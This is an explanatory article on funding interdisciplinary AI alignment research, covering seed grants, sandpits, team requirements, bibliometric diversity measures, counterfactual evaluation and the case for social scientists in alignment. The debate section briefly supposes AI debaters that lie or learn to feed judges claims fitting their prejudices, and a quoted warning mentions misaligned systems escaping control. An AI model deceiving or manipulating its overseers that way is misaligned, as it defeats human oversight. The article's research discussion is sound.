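# How to fund interdisciplinary research teams: the evidence on seed grants, team requirements and sandpits, applied to AI alignment

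## What funders do to create mixed research teams

A research funder with money for AI alignment may want psychologists, economists, philosophers or doctors to work alongside machine-learning researchers. Funders have been trying to bring disciplines together for about half a century. In 2004 Rita Colwell, then director of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), told The Scientist that the NSF had started its first interdisciplinary research programme 30 years before. Funders today mostly use three methods: seed grants, which are small early grants that can lead to larger ones; team requirements, which limit applications to mixed teams; and sandpits, which are residential workshops where strangers design projects and compete for money.

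AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend and stay under human oversight. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs an alignment grant fund called the Alignment Project. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, warned in Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) that highly capable misaligned systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control". The topics in AISI's *Our priority research areas* fall under two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Other disciplines can contribute to both, because people have to work out what humans intend and oversee the systems.

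One option is simply to let everybody apply. AISI offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025 to researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science, and the first 60 projects that AISI chose include work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science. An open call like this lets an economist in. It doesn't put the economist on the same project as an engineer, and a fund can cover a dozen fields while every team in it comes from a single department. (The Alignment Project may well have plenty of mixed teams. The point is only that an open call doesn't guarantee them.)

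### Two ways of mixing disciplines

Interdisciplinary research combines methods or ideas from two or more disciplines, so that each shapes the result. In multidisciplinary research, several disciplines contribute side by side without being combined. The US National Academies' report *Facilitating Interdisciplinary Research* (2005) gives an example of each. Physicists and mathematicians who explore string theory together are doing interdisciplinary research, because the questions have given both groups new insights into their own subjects. An archaeological programme that brings in a geologist for support is multidisciplinary, because the archaeologists use the geologist's explanation of the ground but neither subject changes.

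UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body over the UK's seven research councils, recently had to turn this distinction into rules applicants could follow. According to *Evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode Pilot Scheme* (Davé, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), a project had to integrate its disciplines, benefit each of them, and come from people who had designed it together. The UK's Arts and Humanities Research Council and its Canadian counterpart for the social sciences and humanities made a similar distinction for AI in UKRI's *Expressions of interest*, a 2025 call for researchers to attend a sandpit. They excluded after-the-fact ethical analysis that has no influence on how AI systems are designed, projects that use humanities scholars only as advisers, and humanities projects that use AI as a tool but contribute nothing back to AI.

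Multidisciplinary work is often all a funder needs. A laboratory that wants to know whether a model's medical answers are correct can pay a doctor by the hour to mark them. A special funding method makes sense when the funder wants the doctor to have a say in what the laboratory measures. Lyall, Bruce and colleagues (2013) warned in *The role of funding agencies in creating interdisciplinary knowledge* that standards suffer when interdisciplinary funding goes to projects that are only multidisciplinary.

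### How the money moves and who decides

A seed grant is a small, short award that lets a new team produce first results and then seek larger funding. The teams have little or nothing to show yet, so the committee has to choose among them based on their people and ideas. A different funder often makes the later decision about larger funding. In staged funding, one funder makes both decisions, releasing money in steps and deciding after each step which teams continue.

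A two-stage application differs from staged funding because only the application process is split into stages. Applicants send a short outline, and only those on the shortlist write a full proposal. In the first round of the UKRI scheme that Davé and colleagues evaluated, 979 outlines led to 170 full applications and 36 awards, and the research money started with the awards.

The best-documented seed-grant programme of this kind is the National Academies Keck Futures Initiative, which ran for 15 years from 2003 on a $40 million grant from the W. M. Keck Foundation (National Academies, *Collaborations of Consequence*, 2018). Each year for most of that time, a committee picked a theme on the border of science, engineering and medicine and selected fewer than 150 people to spend three days on it, mostly in groups of eight to ten. The initiative paid everyone's costs. Attendees from US institutions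 could then compete for about $1 million in seed grants, typically of $25,000 to $100,000 and lasting up to two years. The committee that had selected the attendees also chose the grants. The initiative set no requirement of academic rank, so junior researchers could lead projects.

The initiative combined two devices, a meeting and then a grant, and for most of its life it left the next, larger award to other funders. In 2018, at the very end, it made an exception and offered three awards of $500,000, open only to past participants. Applicants scored each other's proposals, 78 in all, an expert panel judged the top 30, and the presidents of the three academies picked the winners.

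A team requirement is a funding rule that applicants must form a group spanning set disciplines or departments. It changes who may apply, but the grant is otherwise ordinary, usually a single award of typical size. The rule affects who is on a team before reviewers read the proposal. It also takes the funder almost no effort to write, which is presumably part of its appeal.

The UKRI scheme is a loose example of a team requirement, because its rule governed the subject of the project and didn't list who had to be on the team. A researcher in Britain whose project crosses the boundaries between research councils normally has to name a lead council, and at least 51% of the project must fall within that council's remit. In 2015 a government-commissioned review by Paul Nurse recommended separate money for work that crosses those boundaries. UKRI launched a £65 million pilot in May 2023. According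 to UKRI's summary of the evaluation, a project had to span the remits of at least two councils. Projects could cost from £200,000 to £1.2 million, of which UKRI paid 80%. Panels of assessors with experience of interdisciplinary work scored the proposals, and UKRI made the final choice. It made 68 awards over two rounds and has since closed the scheme. The British and Canadian humanities funders were more explicit in their AI call, which required every project to have a lead in each country and to involve "meaningful collaboration between humanities or arts scholars and technical AI researchers".

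A sandpit is a facilitated workshop of several days where invited researchers form teams, design projects and compete for funding on the spot or soon after. People apply as individuals. The funder sets aside a sum for the event before knowing which projects it will fund. The money might go to one large project or several small ones, and some of it can pay for feasibility studies or overseas visits.

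The sandpit format comes from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of UKRI's seven councils, which started its IDEAS Factory in 2004. A standard EPSRC sandpit lasts five days and has 20 to 30 participants. A director leads it, helped by mentors who know the subject and facilitators who run the sessions. Others soon copied the idea, and EPSRC names the NSF and NASA as users of its methods.

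EPSRC's accounts differ on who decides which sandpit projects to fund. In its 2021 brochure, *Welcome to the IDEAS Factory*, participants review one another's ideas and make the final funding decision. In its current guidance, *Sandpits*, participants still give feedback on every project, but the director and mentors make the final recommendation to EPSRC. The director and mentors can act as referees because they can't win any of the money, while participants judge projects that compete with their own.

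Funders can also combine a sandpit with a team requirement. The British and Canadian call on AI and the humanities sought 60 people without "preconceived project ideas or teams". They were to meet for three days in Montreal in February 2026 and again online in April. Written bids were due at the end of May, so the funding decision would come some months after the workshop. Under the terms in UKRI's *Artificial intelligence humanities sandpits*, only people who had attended in Montreal could lead a bid. Up to five grants would share £780,000 for researchers in Britain and CAD$1 million for those in Canada. The call also had a team requirement, so a humanities scholar could not submit a bid without a technical partner.

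### Four obstacles

A funder who picks one of these devices is also making a guess about why the mixed team doesn't exist already. There are four usual guesses:

1. The people do not know each other.
2. They know each other but lack the money for a first attempt.
3. They could find the money but lack a reason to team up.
4. They apply together, and reviewers turn them down.

Marvin Cassman, who took part in the discussions that led to the Keck initiative, drew up an overlapping list of problems. He said there were too few meetings where the best people from different fields worked on the most important questions, and too few seed grants to develop new ideas until they were ready for traditional funders. He also listed the lack of a common language and culture between disciplines. This problem mostly appears once people start working together, so whoever runs the workshop or project has to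 deal with it, whichever method the funder has used.

Sandpits help researchers who don't know each other's work to meet. The IDEAS Factory brochure describes how Christopher James, an expert in biomedical signal processing, and Sally Brailsford, who works in operational research, joined the same project on monitoring the health of psychiatric patients at home. Both were at the University of Southampton, but neither had been aware of the other's research until the sandpit. Uwe Aickelin of the University of Nottingham says in the same brochure that academics hardly leave their building in everyday working life. These are a funder's promotional stories, so they show that the obstacle exists but not how common it is. Academic philosophers and researchers at AI companies are presumably even less likely to know each other's work than two researchers at the same university. But if a philosopher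 and an engineer already talk every week, a funder has little reason to pay for a five-day workshop to introduce them.

Seed grants are for people who have met and have an idea but can't yet test it. Large funders like to see preliminary data, which a new team doesn't have. The Keck grants paid for students, equipment and first results so that teams could then apply to larger funders. Alignment teams may need computing time as much as salary, which is why AISI offers cloud computing along with its grants. A seed grant does little for a psychologist who has never met a machine-learning researcher, because the psychologist has nobody to apply with.

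Team requirements suit researchers who could work together but see no advantage in it. The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) repeats an earlier finding that promotion and tenure policies typically lack clear criteria for crediting one person's part in a team's research, which may put younger academics off. Restricting money to mixed teams gives researchers an immediate reason to collaborate, but a team can satisfy the rule by adding a name to the form, and a researcher with no contacts outside the department will look for the nearest eligible person rather than the best one. Seed grants can also give researchers a reason to collaborate, and the Keck initiative saw its grants partly as an incentive to keep working together after the conference.

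None of these devices fully removes the risk that reviewers will reject an interdisciplinary proposal. Davé and colleagues describe how this happens even when a funder finds an expert in each discipline: each expert judges the proposal from inside one field, and its value as a whole falls between the "cracks". They call the evidence for this anecdotal, and rejected applicants may be inclined to blame the reviewers. Some projects also never reach review. One applicant to the UKRI scheme had been planning a project for about five years and had never submitted it because it "just didn't fit anywhere".

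A sandpit avoids the usual written reviews by having people who watched the project take shape judge it. A call with a team requirement makes mixed proposals compete only with each other, although someone still has to judge them. A seed grant only delays the usual review. The team comes back a year or two later with data and a bigger request, and if the larger funder hasn't changed how it reviews proposals, this one goes to the same single-discipline reviewers who would have turned it down at the start.

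## Deciding what counts as success and how to measure it

A funder that judges its seed grants by the larger grants they lead to is partly measuring the decisions of other funders' reviewers, who can turn down a good mixed team. The other outcomes that programmes usually report have weaknesses too. It helps to consider these weaknesses before the first award, partly because a funder that wants to compare winners with rejected applicants may need the applicants' permission to track them.

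### What programmes usually report

Follow-on funding is an attractive measure because a funder can divide it by the money spent, as the University of Michigan does for its MCubed seed programme. The ratio shows that somebody else thought the work worth paying for, but not that the team stayed together, because a computer scientist who wins a large grant alone after a joint seed project can still add to the total. Researchers with good records would also have raised some of the money without the seed grant.

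Joint applications are a useful measure because they appear early. A call that admits only mixed teams produces them automatically, so only those a team later sends elsewhere are informative. Even these may not lead to joint research. *Breaking down silos* (Luke, Carothers and colleagues, 2015) tracked grant applications and papers by members of an American clinical research institute. Among people who joined in the first year, collaboration across disciplines grew faster than collaboration within them, on both measures. When the analysis included people who joined later, applications still became more cross-disciplinary but papers became less so. Luke and colleagues suggested that papers take time to appear and that younger scientists are under pressure to publish in their own fields. If the delay explains the difference, the papers would have caught up, but if the pressure does, joint applications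 overstate how much joint research junior scientists will go on to do.

Joint papers are better evidence of collaboration, but those published soon after a grant ends mostly report work the grant paid for, so they are weak evidence of whether the team will keep working together.

Satisfaction is the easiest thing to measure. UKRI's evaluators collected 1,742 responses from applicants to its cross-council scheme, and Davé and colleagues report that 84% agreed it was supporting breakthrough or disruptive ideas and collaborations. According to the technical annexes by Davé, Martin and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation of the Cross-Research Council Responsive Mode (CRCRM) Pilot Scheme*, the first survey closed before applicants knew the results of the outline stage, so its 650 respondents were describing their hopes for a scheme that hadn't yet funded anyone.

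A more useful question in the same survey was what applicants would do with their proposal if the scheme didn't exist. About 41% said they would rework it for another of UKRI's open schemes, and 23% would take it to a different funder. These are only stated intentions about the counterfactual (what would have happened to the same people without the programme), but they suggest that many of the projects had other possible routes to funding.

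### A test for lasting collaboration

A more demanding test, which a small funder can afford, is whether team members from different disciplines still publish or apply for funding together three to five years after the money ends. The funder judges the team as a whole and counts a collaboration that passes as durable.

The follow-up period starts when the grant ends because papers from the grant itself may still be coming out a year or two later. If two engineers continue without the psychologist, the team doesn't count as a success. Unsuccessful funding applications should count because they show that the team chose to continue. Preprints and conference papers should also count because much machine-learning research appears in those forms. The funder should also check whether the members had published together in the five years before they applied, and report new partnerships separately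 from old ones.

The test has several faults. For a two-year grant, the result is available only five to seven years after the award. A team that solved its problem and parted on good terms fails the test. A psychologist who joins an AI company and works with engineers every day may disappear from the publication databases, although an alignment funder could consider this an excellent result. A one-page questionnaire, sent to both funded and unfunded applicants, would catch some of these cases. The test also measures only whether people kept working together, so someone still has to judge the quality of the research.

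### Measuring the mix of disciplines

To apply the test, a funder has to decide which discipline each person belongs to. Departments are a poor guide because one department can hold several disciplines. Italy instead requires every professor to register in exactly one of 370 fields. Abramo, D'Angelo and Zhang (2018), in *A comparison of two approaches for measuring interdisciplinary research output*, used these registrations to compare the mix of authors' fields on 43,667 publications with the mix of fields in their references. Papers whose authors came from more fields generally had more diverse references, but there were noticeable exceptions. A small funder can copy the Italian method by asking applicants to name their field on the application form.

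Analysts who study references usually separate variety (how many fields appear), balance (how evenly the references are spread among them) and disparity (how different the fields are from each other). Two common measures combine variety and balance. If $p_i$ is the share of references in field $i$, Shannon entropy is $-\sum p_i \ln p_i$ and the Herfindahl index is $\sum p_i^2$. Entropy rises and the Herfindahl index falls as the mix gets more diverse. The Herfindahl index equals 1 when every reference is in one field.

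A paper on how people judge an AI system's explanations might have 50% of its references in computer science, 30% in psychology and 20% in philosophy. Its entropy is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three fields, and its Herfindahl index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. A paper with 90% of its references in one field and 10% in another has an entropy of 0.33 and a Herfindahl index of 0.82.

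Both measures treat all fields as equally far apart. A paper split 50/30/20 between machine learning, computer vision and robotics gets exactly the same scores as the one on explanations, so the scores are a poor guide to how far its authors reached outside their subject. *Diversity and network coherence as indicators of interdisciplinarity* (2009) uses a measure that accounts for the distance between fields, now usually called Rao-Stirling diversity. For each pair of fields, it multiplies the two shares by the distance between the fields and adds up the results: $\sum_{i \neq j} d_{ij}\, p_i p_j$. Abramo and colleagues based their distances on citations, so fields whose journals have similar citation patterns count as close.

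The table uses invented distances between fields for three papers. The distance is 0.8 between any two of computer science, psychology and philosophy, and 0.2 between any two of the computing fields.

| References | Entropy | Herfindahl | Rao-Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% computer science, 30% psychology, 20% philosophy | 1.03 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 50% machine learning, 30% computer vision, 20% robotics | 1.03 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
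| 90% computer science, 10% psychology | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.14 |

The paper on three computing fields is far more diverse than the 90/10 paper by entropy, but slightly less diverse by Rao-Stirling. Both results are valid, so a funder that picks the measure after seeing them can pick its conclusion too. *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018) objects that Rao-Stirling has only two factors, a Herfindahl-type term and distance, and so can't separate all three aspects of diversity.

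The problem goes beyond these three formulas. *Interdisciplinarity metric based on the co-citation network* (2020) notes that scores vary with the metric, the data source and the field classification. *Specification uncertainty* (2024) quotes Wang and Schneider, who compared measures meant to capture the same aspects of interdisciplinarity and found "surprisingly deviant results".

UKRI's evaluators used entropy and the Herfindahl index on proposals, since the projects had no papers yet. Davé and colleagues found the 50 earlier publications closest in meaning to each proposal's title and summary, and measured the mix of fields among them. First-round proposals had an average Herfindahl index of 0.343, against 0.390 for projects from other UKRI programmes, and an average entropy of 1.391 against 1.293. When the evaluators compared each proposal only with projects on similar subjects, the Herfindahl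 gap shrank from 0.048 to 0.016. That is still statistically significant, but the index typically varies by about 0.18 from one project to another, so the difference is very small. (In the second round it was larger, at 0.044.)

None of these measures can show that anybody combined ideas. Abramo and colleagues say that bibliometric methods can't tell multidisciplinary work from interdisciplinary work. Suppose 20% of the references in a paper on deceptive AI are to philosophy. They might all be in the introduction, and any engineer could have designed the experiment that follows. Or the team might have used a philosopher's definition of deception to decide which model outputs counted as deceptive. The score is the same in both cases. UKRI's evaluators also tried a method that looks for signs of integration in the text of proposals, but for a programme with 20 projects it is simplest to have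 somebody read the papers.

### Whether the teams would have formed anyway

Even if 40% of a programme's teams pass the durability test, the programme may have changed nothing. Researchers who apply for team grants differ from those who don't, and committees then choose the strongest applicants, so funded and unfunded researchers differ before the funding starts. This existing difference is called a selection effect.

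Sinergia, a Swiss programme for collaborative research, shows how large the effect can be. *The important thing is not to win, it is to take part* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2019) studied 255 applications to the programme, made by 775 scientists from 2008 to 2012. In 40% of cases the applicants had already published with their co-applicants in the previous five years. They were also established researchers, averaging 31 publications each over that period.

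Ayoubi and colleagues matched each applicant with a similar scientist who hadn't applied and compared how the two groups changed. Applicants went on to publish more, in journals with a higher average impact factor, whether or not they won. Winning made them more likely to publish with their co-applicants but had no significant effect on their individual output. A funder that counted only papers per scientist would have missed the effect on collaboration.

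The result also complicates the choice of comparison group. Rejected applicants have already planned a project together, so comparing winners with them measures what the money adds beyond the effect of applying. Comparing winners with people who never applied measures the effect of the whole call, including applying, but the two groups may differ in ways that publication records don't show, such as whether they had a good idea and a willing partner.

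In its *Rapid evidence review of counterfactual methodologies to evaluate research & innovation programmes* (2024) for UKRI, the consultancy Frontier Economics ranked the available methods on the Maryland scale, which runs up to 5 for the most convincing evidence of cause and effect. The table uses those levels and places lotteries with other forms of random assignment.

| Design | Level | What it can support |
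|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of grants or places | 5 | The programme caused the difference, for the kind of people who took part |
| Lottery among fundable proposals | 5 | The grant caused the difference, for proposals in the draw |
| Comparison just above and below a funding cut-off | 4 | The grant caused the difference, for borderline proposals |
| Difference-in-differences | 3 | The grant probably caused the difference, if both groups were on the same path beforehand |
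| Figures for winners only | Below 3 | What happened, but not why |

With random assignment, chance decides who gets the money, so with enough teams the funded and unfunded groups are alike in talent, prior friendships and everything else. Funders dislike giving grants to weak proposals at random, and Frontier Economics found only one evaluation of a research or innovation programme that had built randomisation into its design. A lottery among fundable proposals avoids most of this objection, because reviewers first remove the proposals that nobody should fund. The teams that lose the draw then serve as the comparison group. Some of them will find money elsewhere, so the comparison measures the effect of this particular grant, not the effect of being funded at all.

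A cut-off comparison needs no lottery, because it assumes that teams just above and just below the funding line are nearly the same. The funder has to stick to its ranking, and there must be enough teams near the line. The second round of the UKRI scheme had 98 full applications and 32 awards. Comparing the ten teams on each side of the line would give a study of only 20 teams.

Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. If joint publishing rises from 20% to 50% among funded pairs and from 20% to 35% among similar unfunded pairs, the estimated effect is 15 percentage points. This was the most common method in Frontier Economics' review, probably because evaluators can apply it retrospectively. The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the grant. That assumption is doubtful for collaborations, because people tend to apply together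 when they have just found something to work on, and they might soon have published together anyway.

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *Innovation Experiments*, argue that researchers shouldn't always try to remove selection, since who chooses to take part may be the most important thing about an institution. If a call for alignment proposals persuades philosophers who had never thought about AI to apply, the funder has achieved something that an experiment randomising only among applicants won't measure.

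### How many teams a study needs

Suppose that 30% of mixed teams would still be working together without a grant, and the funder hopes to raise this to 45%. Studies usually aim for 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting the rise if it is real, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it isn't. The number of teams needed in each arm (the funded group and the comparison group) is roughly

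$$n = \frac{7.85 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where 7.85 comes from the chosen power and error rate. With $p_1 = 0.30$ and $p_2 = 0.45$, this gives 7.85 × 0.4575 / 0.0225, or about 160 teams in each arm. With 60 in each arm, only a rise of about 25 points, from 30% to 55%, is reliably detectable. A study of that size would miss a true rise of 15 points about six times in ten, and the funder might then close a programme that worked.

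Few programmes for mixed teams are big enough for an evaluation to detect modest effects reliably. UKRI's scheme received 268 full applications over its two rounds and made 68 awards. Even if all the applications had been fundable and UKRI had chosen all the winners by lottery, it could have reliably detected a rise from 30% only if the rise was about 19 percentage points or more.

Counting each researcher separately doesn't add independent observations, since members of one team succeed or fail together. Boudreau and Lakhani note more generally that in innovation experiments a single observation may require many people.

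Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, worked through a different trial, one that would test whether lotteries choose better health research than committees do. Their example needed 264 funded studies from 1,320 applications. Using one large funder with four panels, it would take 7.3 years just to allocate the grants, and the results would arrive in about year 17. (Their trial aimed for 90% power and a health outcome that takes years to appear, so a study of collaboration would be quicker.)

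### What a small programme can do instead

Smaller grants make larger samples possible. Funding 160 teams would cost £8 million at the Alignment Project's minimum of £50,000 each, but £1.6 million at £10,000 each. Since 2023, the British Academy has awarded grants of the smaller size in the humanities and social sciences by lottery among all the proposals that reviewers judge good enough. The Research on Research Institute's *AFIRE Funders' Forum Event series (2024-2025)* reports that more than 2,000 applications had already entered the draw. The Academy is still tracking the outcomes. These are ordinary small research grants, not grants for interdisciplinary teams, but they show that a funder can reach the sample size needed.

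Funders can also get enough teams by pooling, which Stafford and colleagues recommend. Five funders with 32 funded and 32 unfunded teams each would have enough between them if they agreed in advance on the outcome and the follow-up period. Merle Jacob of Lund University, who reviewed the paper, questioned how practical this was, because cases with several funders are rare and run into differences of authority and jurisdiction. Jacob suggested testing the method across several of one funder's own schemes. Alignment funders might need only a looser arrangement, in which each runs its own draw and all use the same durability test.

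A funder can also randomise places at an event instead of grants. If four sandpits each had 25 places and 100 suitable applicants, drawing lots would produce 100 participants and a comparison group of 300. If 30% of the comparison group later publish or apply with someone from another discipline, a rise of about 16 percentage points among participants would be detectable. In practice the rise would need to be somewhat larger, because people at the same sandpit influence each other. Organisers can also randomise who meets whom at the event, as researchers did in an experiment at Harvard Medical School.

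If turning people away is unacceptable, the funder can keep the call open to everyone and send personal invitations to a random half of a mailing list. The National Academies' *Experimental Approaches to Improving Research Funding Programs* (2024) calls this a randomised encouragement design. It suits questions about recruitment. With about 140 people in each half, the funder could detect a rise in the application rate from 5% to 15% and would have the answer within months.

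Randomizing invitations is much worse for measuring lasting collaboration, because most people ignore them. If an invitation raises participation from 5% to 25%, a 15-point gain among the extra participants becomes only 3 points across everyone on the list, and the study needs roughly 25 times as many people as one that randomizes participation itself.

Some funders already control the number of applications by using a lottery to decide who may submit a full proposal. RoRI's *'Lottery First' methods* reports that Denmark's Villum Foundation has done this in its last two rounds and Germany's Freiraum teaching programme has done it since 2023. Independent researchers have studied the Freiraum lottery's effects on gender equality, costs and applicants' satisfaction. A lottery at this stage involves far more people than one among finalists, and those who lose have written only a short expression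 of interest.

Funders have become more willing to experiment on their own practices, but most of this work concerns how they choose proposals, not what happens to teams. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* reports a UKRI trial in which applicants reviewed each other's proposals, which made decisions 53–65% faster than in typical calls. The unit also ran simulations and trials of partial randomisation, in which proposals near the budget line go into a lottery, and found too little evidence that it is a highly effective funding tool. That finding concerns lotteries as a way of choosing proposals. Even a lottery that picks no better than a committee gives the funder a fair comparison group, which a committee can't.

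Stafford (2026), in *Funder Experiments, Experimental Funders*, describes a cheaper kind of experiment, the shadow experiment, in which a funder tests a new procedure alongside the old one without acting on the result. UKRI is leading one to test whether its staff can predict which proposals are least likely to succeed. A funder can learn from a shadow experiment which proposals a different method would have picked, but not whether those teams would have lasted, because it doesn't act on those picks.

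Stafford defines an experiment loosely enough that a small funder can run one. The design has to allow some inference about cause, and the funder has to declare its main outcome and analysis in advance and commit to publishing whatever it finds. Ten teams show almost nothing alone, so a fund that makes ten awards a year needs to publish its results for the experiment to be worthwhile. Another funder can then combine those results with its own, if both have recorded the same things about funded and rejected applicants.

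## Finding people outside the field and bringing them in

A funder can mix disciplines only if people outside machine learning want to work on alignment, and most of those people already have careers in other fields. The best-known appeal to them is *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which Geoffrey Irving, now AISI's chief scientist, wrote with Amanda Askell when both worked at OpenAI. The paper proposed specific experiments for social scientists to run, so we can check what came of the proposal.

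### Why alignment might need social scientists

One way to align an AI system is to ask people many questions about which of two actions is better, train a model to predict their answers, and then train the system to do what the model predicts people would prefer. Engineers can improve the training, but the system will still learn the wrong thing if the answers are bad. People know too little about some subjects, lack time to think others through, and may answer differently when a question is reworded. Irving and Askell argued that only experiments on people could show how much these problems matter, and that running those experiments takes more than a background in machine learning.

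Their main example was debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks a winner. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who had never thought about passports can now choose sensibly. Debate is meant to favour honest arguments because an opponent can expose a lie.

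But if a judge accepts claims that fit a prejudice, the systems will learn to supply them. Irving and Askell guessed that debate corrects the mistakes of judges above a certain ability and amplifies the mistakes of judges below it. They called this only an intuition, and nobody knew whether people were above that threshold.

AI systems in 2019 couldn't debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play their part. Two people would debate, one of them lying, and a third would judge. Nobody would need to know any machine learning, but the experiments are hard to design. The experimenter has to know the right answer while the judge doesn't, and the debaters have to know more than the judge, who still needs to be able to check a few facts. Tone of voice and hesitation mustn't give the liar away, because an AI system might show no such signs. The debaters also have to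 lie well, which experts in most subjects have never practised. If the honest debater wins because the other lies badly, the result doesn't carry over to AI.

They had tried two versions informally. In one, the debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it and one pixel that each could reveal at the end. The honest player usually won. But a judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, since people find it hard to invent details that fast. In the other version, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson. The layperson misunderstood the question, the honest debater didn't notice, and the layperson believed the liar. In a second expert debate the judge could interrupt, and every judge picked the honest debater. A handful of games among colleagues is very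 weak evidence about debate, but it does support their point that designing these experiments takes a skill they lacked.

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" called for researchers from experimental and social psychology, cognitive science, economics and political science, as well as neuroscience and law. They would study how to identify good judges, whether people who judge well on one subject also do so on others, whether training helps, and whether groups do better than individuals. The precedent was Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which had found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years.

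Irving and Askell announced that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists to run the experiments, and they met regularly with a group at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. Two years later, in *Seeking social science students / collaborators interested in AI existential risks* (2021), Vael Gates wrote that, as far as Gates knew, neither OpenAI nor Ought, which had also advertised such jobs, was still doing this work. Irving, who had by then moved to DeepMind, replied that he was working there with social scientists in governance, ethics and psychology.

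Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University eventually ran the experiment in 2023. They had people debate questions about a text that the judge hadn't read. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard only one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

AI systems can now debate in ordinary language, so debate experiments no longer need people to stand in for them. This avoids the problem of human debaters who lie badly, but it also makes it harder for a psychologist to do the work alone. Irving and Askell wanted to know how judges cope with debaters who have practised until they win. Studying this now requires an engineer to train the debaters and a psychologist to assess the judges. The argument for a mixed team is therefore stronger than it was in 2019, when engineers and psychologists could have done their parts separately.

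More recently, Roytburg and Miller (2025) called for another kind of expertise in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They want alignment researchers to borrow participatory design, in which the people a system will affect help design it, to work out which human values the system should follow.

### The objection that most of them should do something else

Gates has a doctorate in computational cognitive science, has run experiments with thousands of participants, and spent several years looking for a way to use that background in AI safety. In *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research* (2022), Gates concluded that the title of Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had misled people, because the job they described was for someone with roughly a quantitative PhD in cognitive science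 who could program and work with machine-learning researchers. Gates estimated that zero to two such jobs came up each year. An applicant for one at DeepMind told Gates that the early stages covered neural networks and coding, but not research on human subjects.

Gates advised social scientists to go straight into technical safety research if they could, or into theory if they were mathematically minded. Gates advised the others to consider AI policy, operations, or recruiting and teaching new researchers. Gates thought research about the field itself, such as surveys of AI researchers, was worth doing but doubted it could absorb many more people. In a footnote, Gates listed the subjects whose graduates could contribute without a background in AI: mathematics, physics and "maybe philosophy and theoretical economics".

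The job count was a snapshot of mid-2022. Gates's favourite criticism of the post, from a reviewer, was that it "conflates job security with true demand". Someone choosing a career has to care about vacancies, but funders partly determine how many there are. Gates's doubts about talent have a similar weakness. Gates would have been more willing to recruit from social science if more of the best alignment researchers had come from it, but the field had hired hardly any social scientists, so few would have been among the best researchers however able they were.

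Gates's point about skills is harder to dismiss. If a psychologist can't do much for alignment without technical knowledge, a grant has to pay either for the psychologist to learn it or for a partner who already has it. The need for technical knowledge varies by subject. One commenter on the post, with a background in computing and law, had worked on AI safety projects for the UK government and found the sociologists on those teams "massively useful" for policy, but declined to judge whether they would help with purely technical work.

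The table compares these claims. The last column is a judgement of how much of the work an outsider could do without an engineer.

| Problem | People wanted | Who wants them | Help needed from engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people tell which AI debater is honest? | Experimental psychologists, cognitive scientists | Irving and Askell | A lot, to train the debaters |
| Which moral disagreements survive careful thought? | Moral psychologists, philosophers | Irving and Askell | Little at first |
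| How will AI systems with different goals deal with each other? | Game theorists, other economists | Gates | Little for theory, more for tests |
| What should governments require of AI companies? | Political scientists, lawyers, sociologists | Gates and commenters | Technical advice |
| Whose values should a system follow? | Researchers in participatory design | Roytburg and Miller | Access to how the system learns |

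Willing newcomers may be easier to find than people to supervise them. When Gates advertised in 2021 for students to work on questions between social science and AI risk, about 30 people replied, many of them willing to work without pay or credit. Gates took on eight, who were to work nine hours a week for two months with half an hour of supervision each week, and was unsure about doing it again because of the time it took. The applicants were readers of a forum on effective altruism, a movement that already takes AI risk seriously, so their response is weak evidence of how an ordinary psychology department would react.

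### What it costs to move an established researcher

A student has little to give up by changing fields. A professor with a reputation in another subject has more to give up, and the best evidence on how much comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs open competitions in which scientists propose their own topics, but it also issues calls that set money aside for particular topics. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) reports that NIH staff say they use these calls to fill "portfolio gaps", which is roughly what an alignment funder does when it advertises for philosophers.

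Myers paired every scientist in the data with every call they could have answered, which gave about 20 million pairs. Scientists applied in about one of every 1,800 pairs. To measure how far each call was from a scientist's earlier publications, Myers used the method behind PubMed's lists of related articles, which scores two texts as more similar when they share topics, especially rare ones. Because more money also attracts more competitors, which discourages people from applying, Myers predicted how many competitors each scientist would expect and controlled for that number.

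A call's closeness to a scientist's past work mattered much more than the money it offered. In one version of Myers's analysis, a call one standard deviation closer raised the chance of attracting the scientist by about 17 in 10,000, while one standard deviation more money raised it by about 4 in 10,000. Most of the response came from people whose work was already very near the topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the closest 1% had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

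Myers then calculated that the NIH would have to offer about four times as much grant money to get scientists to accept a project one standard deviation further from their past work. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a blog post that reproduces the abstract of an earlier draft of his paper, gives the increase as $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is a short distance. Myers's example is a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would be to test a dengue vaccine in monkeys. A project one standard deviation further away would be a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. It takes the fourfold increase to move a researcher that far, and most people outside virology would barely notice the difference.

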